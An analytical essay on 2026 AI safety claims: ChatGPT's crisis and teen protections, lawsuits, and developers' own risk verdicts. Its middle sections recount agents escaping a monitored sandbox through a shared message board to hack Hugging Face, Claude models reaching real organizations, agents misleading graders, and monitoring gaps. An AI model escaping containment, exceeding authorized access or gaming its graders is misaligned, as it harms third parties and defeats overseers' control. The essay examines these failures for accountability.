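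OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the model and to grade it. This is reasonable if the guidelines describe what helps people in distress, but if they are wrong or incomplete, the model can score better without helping anyone more. The published figures don't measure outcomes, such as whether people called the crisis line, told a friend or hurt themselves.

The estimates from real use are also incomplete because OpenAI can grade only the conversations its software identifies. The company had admitted in August that the software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. ChatGPT may well respond worst to the same subtle messages that the software misses, which would make the true failure rate higher than the measured one.

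### What a small failure rate means for a billion users

Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI's 0.15% meant that about 1.2 million of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI has not published the share of this group that received harmful responses. At a hypothetical rate of 2% a week before the update, 24,000 people would have received one each week. If the update cut that rate by 65%, to 0.7%, 8,400 people a week still would.

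By September 2026 OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users. With the same share in crisis and the same failure rate, the number would be back up to 10,500 a week. The update would still have prevented most of the harmful responses, but user growth would have cancelled part of the gain.

A failure rate low enough to reassure most people would be very hard to verify. If ChatGPT failed only ten of the 1.5 million users in crisis each week, its failure rate would be one in 150,000. To verify that rate by the rule of three, OpenAI would have to check the conversations of about 450,000 such users and find no harmful responses. Its hard test on suicide and self-harm had somewhat more than 1,000 conversations, and clinicians graded 630 responses on the subject.

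Large numbers can also make ChatGPT look more dangerous than it is. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, so the 1.2 million figure mostly reflects how many people use ChatGPT. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it beforehand. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, the difference would be 900 deaths a year, which nobody could detect by counting lawsuits. ChatGPT may also help many people who have nobody else to talk to, and a fair estimate of its overall effect should include them.

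### Testing the promises to teenagers

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. It promised "stronger built-in safety protections" and said ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who linked their account to their child's would receive alerts in certain high-risk situations, which would now include eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm. But the eating disorder alerts did not start until 10 September, and OpenAI did not tell parents when they went live.

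That date comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families. Its testers ran a set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August and again after the launch, for more than 4,000 prompts in all. For the mental health part, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a crisis line, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service.

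ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. The clinicians who reviewed its responses thought much of the advice was sound. However, it suggested a crisis resource for 74% of the 201 prompts, down from 77% before the launch and below the institute's standard of 95%. The share of responses that named a crisis line fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

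With 201 prompts, a fall from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance. The drop in mentions of crisis lines is harder to attribute to chance, but the teen version may not be the cause, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. A response without a crisis resource can still offer a teenager some help, since nearly all the responses mentioned an adult. A chatbot can also refer people too often, and teenagers may learn to ignore such advice. ChatGPT suggested a resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which needed one.

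The tests of emotional dependence used 168 prompts on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most responses were similar to those from before the launch. ChatGPT named a favourite colour, and when a tester said that friends worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI could have checked its promise before launch by reading the transcripts.

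To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen teenagers' accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert in these shorter tests. In tests that ran for weeks, two alerts arrived before the launch, one of them three days late. Two more arrived after the launch, both within an hour.

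*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice, and that much of the alert testing had taken place before the accounts finished linking, which can take several hours. The timing objection is good and might also explain why only the older accounts produced alerts. The institute had concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, but four alerts are weak evidence for that. However, when the institute checked, it found that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for more than the three hours OpenAI said they needed. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after seeing a draft of the findings, so parents who linked an account before then had no reason to expect a delay.

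OpenAI also said that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in the number of crisis lines displayed to users under 18 during the period. That number could have risen because more teenagers were using ChatGPT or because more of them were in distress. To judge whether the control works, outsiders would need to know the share of teenagers in crisis who saw a crisis line. Like Meta with its teen tools, OpenAI responded to a test of a control with a figure that outsiders could not use to evaluate that control.

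A second test produced a worse result. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarizes *Safety Not Found*, in which researchers posed as children and judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful. The share rose to 82% when they tried to get around the safeguards. They also said ChatGPT almost always failed to alert parents. Newsroom America doesn't give the number of responses or the standard for calling one harmful, so the 41% is hard to compare with the institute's results.

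It calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm and credits that group with an earlier report, *Fake friend* (2025), which is by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. For *Fake friend*, researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and held conversations based on 20 prompts for each. They also sent prompts through OpenAI's interface for software developers and judged 638 of 1,200 responses, or 53%, harmful. That interface doesn't reproduce the protections on a teenager's account, so the fall from 53% to 41% is weak evidence that ChatGPT improved. OpenAI responded to *Fake friend* by saying its work was ongoing (PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*).

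### Whether simulated teenagers are a fair test

Researchers can't ethically ask suicidal teenagers to test a chatbot, and outsiders can't read private conversations, so testers have to pose as users in distress. Whether that is a fair test depends on the claim they are testing. Posing as a 13-year-old is a reasonable way to test a parental alert, because OpenAI's software has to respond to the same words whoever types them. If one clear message of distress triggers no alert, that shows the alert can fail, and a dozen such cases suggest that it often fails under those conditions.

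A simulation is a poor way to estimate how often real teenagers receive harmful responses. Testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so 41% of the responses they receive could be harmful even if the figure for real teenagers were far below 1%. OpenAI's tests have the same limitation because they also consist of hard cases.

Tests can be too easy because testers tend to state the problem plainly, while a real teenager may only hint at it over several weeks. Common Sense Media (2025) and researchers at Stanford found that ChatGPT and three rival chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but still consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions common among young people.

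The institute spent seven days testing whether OpenAI's software would recognize a 13-year-old using an account registered to an adult, and the software never did. OpenAI says this can take up to two weeks, so the test was too short to show that the software doesn't work. It did show that a child could go a week without the full teenage protections.

OpenAI could settle much of this by letting outside clinicians grade a random sample of real conversations, with identifying details removed. The sample would have to include some conversations that OpenAI's software had not flagged, so that the clinicians could find what the software misses.

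### Oregon's lawsuit

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over ChatGPT's influence on teenagers, and Oregon followed on 17 November. Oregon's complaint, described in OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), seeks at least $2.035 billion. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection law by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it lacked adequate safeguards. It also alleges that the company often fails to confirm a parent's consent and that the teen version did not alert parents when children asked about suicide or eating disorders.

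Oregon attorney general Dan Rayfield said, "OpenAI knows that ChatGPT is harming children," in the state's press release, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). He told OPB that no particular incident in the state had prompted the suit. After the earlier state lawsuits, OpenAI said it would keep working with experts and adding safeguards, and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders.

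No court has ruled on Oregon's claims, and the suit does not independently confirm the outside tests. *Safety Not Found* says that earlier research by the same group is helping the state's case, so the suit and the tests may rest on some of the same evidence. But if the case goes ahead, Oregon's lawyers can demand records that no outside tester has seen, including those showing how often ChatGPT gave teenagers in crisis a hotline and how often OpenAI alerted their parents.

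## OpenAI's isolated test environment in 2026

Outsiders could test OpenAI's promises about ChatGPT by opening accounts, but they can't watch the company test unreleased models. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI assured the public that its environments were "continuously monitored". In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left a test environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

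OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in. But some of what they knew never reached the people in charge of responding, and the tests resumed after two days of repairs.

### What the assurance covered

The assurance comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks. In the security section, OpenAI also described its models as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning they run on isolated virtual computers with limited access to outside networks. OpenAI knew of the danger, as it listed loss of control as one of four categories of severe risk and defined it to include a model evading its developer's controls.

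OpenAI did not state what the monitors looked for, how quickly staff would learn of a problem or how many problems the monitors might miss. The assurance was also narrower than most readers would assume. The security section mainly covers protecting OpenAI's models and data from theft, and the remark about sandboxes appears under insider threats. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI wrote that its procedures for severe risks apply to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

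The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release, so developers' risk reports on released models would not have covered it either. OpenAI's sentence about monitoring makes no exception for prototypes, although the company could argue that it never vouched for such tests. Prototypes may need the most monitoring, because nobody yet knows what they can do.

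### Who noticed what, and when

The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 is unusually detailed about what its staff saw before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has described no response |
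| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network, and staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared service | They shut the service down and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
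| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet, which began the intrusion | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity again | Staff began stopping the tests, connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

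The framework appeared about two days after the internal team saw agents on the internet. OpenAI has not said whether the people who wrote it knew about this. They probably didn't, since even the leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about the message board. If the writers didn't know, their assurance was sincere but reflected only what they had been able to learn.

Whether the assurance was false depends on what "monitored" meant. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring of models' behaviour had focused on the work it considered riskiest and was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". A reader who thought OpenAI was watching everything its agents did was wrong. But OpenAI also ran ordinary security tools, which raised the alarm on 27 June and 19 July. If the assurance referred only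 to those tools, it may have been true even though agents could hack for eleven days without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

### What the people in charge did not know

By 5 July at least two groups of staff had seen the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the wider implications of the board and the internet access "were not yet understood".

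METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents on supposedly separate tests were using the board to pool what they found. Someone who knew only about the damaged service could reasonably have treated the problem as a break-in at one place.

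If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. An escape will usually involve only one or two agents if they are really isolated from one another, but it can soon involve them all if they share a message board.

OpenAI hasn't explained why the information did not reach its leaders. In its August report, it promises to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause a test and who approves restarting it. This suggests staff were unsure who could make those decisions. At NASA, too, the officials who approved Challenger's launch never learned that the booster engineers had first advised against it.

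### Why the repairs did not hold

On 5 and 6 July OpenAI's security staff responded much as a competent team would to a break-in. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and told the software's maker about the flaw. The repairs seemed to work at first, because three early attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt service failed. But agents found another way out less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

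Repairing the latest flaw does little if many others remain. For example, suppose a service has four unknown flaws and agents have an even chance of finding each one during a round of tests. The chance that they find at least one is 94%, and repairing one flaw lowers it only to 88%. Waymo had the same difficulty with its updates for construction zones.

The repairs also did not change the agents' reasons for looking for a way out. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent, so it rarely gave up. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and some of the agents had trained while the earlier board was in use. The agents kept what they had learned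 even though rebuilding the service erased the board.

A leader who knew all this might have replaced the impossible tasks, cut the agents off from the shared service entirely or kept the tests on hold. Any of these would have delayed OpenAI. OpenAI cut off access to the service on 20 July and later removed the service from the test environment.

### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has ruled on these claims.

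The allegation about internal policies may prove the most informative, because a court can compare a written policy with what staff did much more easily than it can interpret "continuously monitored". Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The state wants a court order against unfair practices, repayment of losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

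Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own security tool raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff linked the alarm to the attack the next day, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacting the company. OpenAI's version is more specific and could be checked against Hugging Face's records. In both versions, the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it.

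Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number means little without a definition of losing control, because opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a company's servers might each count as one incident.

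The number of tests matters too, because even a low rate can produce many losses of control. OpenAI has reviewed records of millions of attempts by its models to complete tasks. If it lost control 80 times in a million attempts, or 1 in 12,500, ten million attempts at the same rate would produce 800 losses of control. The dates of any incidents would also help, because those before 28 May would weigh against the framework's assurance and those since August would weigh against OpenAI's claim to have strengthened its controls.

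In September OpenAI had published six reports of concerning behaviour, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking and disclosing cases in which models act against their developers' intentions. One report may describe several events, and the two counts may use different definitions, so the difference between six and 80 doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing a list of every incident with its date and severity.

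### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI had addressed some of these criticisms in August, before the lawsuit, conceding that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight is a good defence of the advice on 27 June, because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking may have looked normal. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff handled that month without any harm following. The advice may have been an early case of the normalization of deviance, but nobody can tell without knowing the staff's reasons for it.

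The defence that the problem is clear only in hindsight is weaker for the other two dates. The environment was supposed to keep those agents off the internet, so that control had already failed when a team saw them there in late May. By 5 July, staff had found an administrator-level break-in. They did not need to know about Hugging Face to see that this was serious, but without knowing about the message board they could easily underestimate how likely it was to recur.

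OpenAI also replied that it had deliberately switched off safeguards for the tests. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. OpenAI found in early experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make attacks on systems outside the task more than 100 times less likely. That is reassuring for its customers, but without those protections in the tests, everyone else depended mainly on isolation and monitoring.

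Smalley reported that after California sued, an OpenAI spokesperson said the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. A good deal of evidence supports this. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Four days before California's lawsuit, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their case, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists alleged incidents including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

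The reply may be a fair objection to suing only one company, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI monitored its environments adequately. If several developers wrongly believed they had contained their agents, similar assurances from the rest of the industry also deserve less trust.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's tests failed in a different way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company said in July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

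OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier, while Anthropic had left an opening where it believed there was one. Anthropic's mistake was much easier to catch, because someone could have tried to open an ordinary web page from inside the environment before each test. The same check would probably have reassured OpenAI on 6 July, when the first attempts to reach outside sites failed. But OpenAI needed to know how long its barrier would withstand hundreds of capable agents searching for a gap, which no quick check can establish.

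Neither company could rely on its models to stop by themselves. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but then went back to thinking about its goal. Anthropic's instructions probably made the problem worse, because telling a model that everything around it is simulated gives it a better excuse to continue.

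Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to mislead the software that graded them, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Both companies were judging their own models. Anthropic's four cases also leave out one that British government testers reported. They can't safely be compared with the 80 in California's complaint, because the two counts may cover very different kinds of event.

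### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. It also extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) runs in which its more capable models use tools. The company estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It took these steps partly because its next model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Because they delayed its work and used so much computing power, these steps are better evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously than any statement it made. They also show that it will sometimes stop work, which makes its later decisions to proceed more informative.

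OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity after one of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Uncertainty is now a reason to stop, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it was treated as a reason to go ahead. Under this rule, staff would probably have paused the test on 27 June, unless they had dismissed the alert as normal behaviour for a hacking test.

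OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitor it used for its investigation. If the new system benefited in the same way, its ability to catch this attack is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. An earlier alert also would not have been enough by itself, since staff had received one two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

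When OpenAI published its technical report, it was still developing tools to stop tests across the company and rules for when staff must escalate a warning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on severe risks. The Next Web noted that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for that document. It also quoted OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", a more candid statement than most builders make after a failure.

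METR and Redwood Research independently checked how the agents behaved. The security firm CrowdStrike helped confirm what had happened, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI has kept the review of its staff's decisions largely in-house, and in August it was still examining why staff had not responded sooner.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, two days after California sued, again listed sandboxes and monitoring among the company's safeguards. OpenAI could support this assurance by staging escapes without warning the staff on duty, then publishing how many the staff noticed and how long they took to pause the test. If they caught 300 staged escapes in a row, the rule of three would put the chance of missing one below about 1%, though only for escapes like those staged. These drills would test the staff's decisions as well as the software, which did raise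 the alarm on 27 June.

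## Frontier AI developers' published verdicts on their own models

OpenAI's assurance about monitoring was one sentence in a document covering the whole company. Frontier AI developers also publish long reports on particular models, which usually end with a verdict that the risk of catastrophe is "low" or "very low". METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's verdicts and agreed with them, but it thought some of the evidence was too weak to support them. Developers explain their verdicts better than they did in early 2025, but the verdicts still rely heavily on judgement, and there are almost no outcomes to compare them with.

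### How a developer reaches a verdict

Developers base these verdicts on a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on catastrophic risks. A framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company would then need. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

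Before a release, staff test whether the model has reached one of these capability thresholds. If it has, or if they can't tell, they add safeguards and judge how much risk remains. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards the model needs. Executives can approve or reject its advice, so the group can't stop a release itself. A committee of the board oversees the executives' decisions. OpenAI began overhauling its rules in August 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

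### From test scores to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is detailed enough for readers to follow how Anthropic got from its tests to its verdict. Anthropic released the model in two forms: Fable 5.1, which is for everyone and filters dangerous requests in biology and hacking, and Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users and has looser filters.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new ones.

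Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did poorly on a test of evading the screening used by companies that make DNA to order, but Anthropic doubts that this test measures anything real and plans to drop it. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the CB-1 threshold and treated it as if it had.

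The evidence on CB-2 was more mixed. Experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemists thought the help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2.

In another exercise, five teams with both biology and AI expertise had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had only general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

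That exercise suggests the model can replace some specialists. Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. Both findings can be true, because a good plant pathologist is not one of the few people in the world who could design a new weapon. But the size of the gap between those two levels of expertise is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic said it held its view "with some uncertainty".

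Judgement entered at every step:

| Step | What Anthropic had | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | Accounts of how someone might build a weapon | How much help is too much |
| Interpret the tests | Scores, and the levels it had chosen as notable | Whether a high score means that a real person could build a weapon |
| Weigh the experts' ratings | Ratings by a small panel on a scale from 0 to 4 | How far the model is from a world-leading expert |
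| Credit the safeguards | Filters, access controls, rewards for reporting weaknesses, security against theft | How often these would fail against a determined attacker |
| State the verdict | All of the above | What probability the word "low" covers |

Anthropic's verdict on CB-1 was that the safeguards made catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible".

The choice of threshold may have mattered most. Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The old version covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to develop new weapons, and Anthropic acknowledged that its models might do that. The new version covers only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. One argument for the change is that a good textbook also helps significantly.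 But when a company moves a threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders can't tell whether the models are still safe enough or the standard has dropped. The practical effect here was limited because Anthropic kept extra restrictions on biology research for Mythos 5.1.

The final word is also hard to interpret. In its *Risk Report* (2026) from August, Anthropic based its verdict on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, on eight claims in ordinary language. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that if it exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 80% gets a 0.2% chance of misalignment that the safeguards wouldn't contain. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 60% gets 4%, which is 20 times as high.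 (Both figures overstate the chance of catastrophe, because such a model might never attempt one.)

Anthropic confused its own risk terms in a summary published in June, which described the alignment risk of an earlier model, Mythos 5, as "low". Anthropic (2026) later corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to reflect its uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests. Senior staff disagreed about the change.

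Most customers never see these qualifications. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5's June launch, began by calling it a model "that we've made safe for general use", though it later mentioned risks.

### A critic's objections in 2025 and what has changed

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). Stein-Perlman objected mainly that the companies seldom explained why their results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain how it knew this or what result would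 have changed that conclusion.

He also argued that poor testing made models look weaker than they were. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, so the company's verdict was right, but its tests had not ruled the danger out.

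Anthropic has since answered part of the first objection. For CB-1, it publishes the scores it considers notable and compares the model with human experts, and it treated Mythos 5.1 as dangerous after seeing high scores. The objection still partly applies to CB-2, because that threshold describes a kind of expert and no test score corresponds to it.

Outsiders have also gained access to more evidence. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR assesses a whole company at intervals, without waiting for a release (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026), so its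 assessments could cover research prototypes like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The companies decided which of their private information METR could publish.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic has also asked METR to review its risk reports. METR (2025) saw unredacted drafts and other unpublished material for the first review, in October 2025. In March 2026 METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak, and it worried that the model had behaved well in tests because it recognized them as tests. METR also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so more may have gone undetected.

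The second review of Opus 4.6 was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model automating research and development, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because it was too small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the verdict because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any reports that the model had automated an important field in the months since its release. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

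Even when a verdict is correct, inadequate evidence for it is a reason to doubt the next verdict, which may concern a more capable model. Asking METR only whether Opus 4.6 was safe would not have revealed how weak this evidence was.

METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). It depends on the companies more for data than for this access. Its check of Mythos 5.1 covered AI research, not weapons, and relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). If Anthropic had misunderstood its own model, METR would have had only a modest chance of noticing.

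### Reviews without the developers' help

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

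Plans for assurance processes were especially weak, and no company scored above 30% for them. These processes are meant to produce positive evidence that a model is safe when security and restrictions on its use are not enough. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which helps explain why a word like "low" is hard to interpret. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. However, the scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

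*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examines a single argument in the most detail. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company said that to do this, a model would need to understand its own situation and be able to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked both abilities.

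Six reviewers spent about four person-months on this safety case. They mapped how a model used inside Google could cause severe harm, looked for counterexamples, and considered how much more likely the test results were if each claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

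They also questioned whether a model needs great stealth to do severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. This accident shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks even when nobody hides it, and a model might make such a change on purpose.

To its credit, Google DeepMind listed several possible weaknesses in its own argument. But it neither estimated how likely they were nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model would need to know both.

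The reviewers set out to show that the model was unsafe, a technique for countering the builder's bias, so they could be expected to find faults. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision or had published it only as research. If it was only research, their standard was too strict. They praised the company for publishing enough to criticize, and thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They also warned that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, did.

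### A verdict that Anthropic corrected

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains a rare example of a developer finding that an earlier verdict had been wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

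In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk "very low". It now thinks the rating should have been "low", because the earlier assessment had not considered these platforms. Anthropic was probably sincerely mistaken about whether a control was working.

Anthropic then used one of its models to search everything the contractors had typed. Nearly all of the 1,197 conversations it flagged came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us", rather than treating the result as proof that the system had worked. That was the right inference, and the managers of the Shuttle's booster seals failed to make it.

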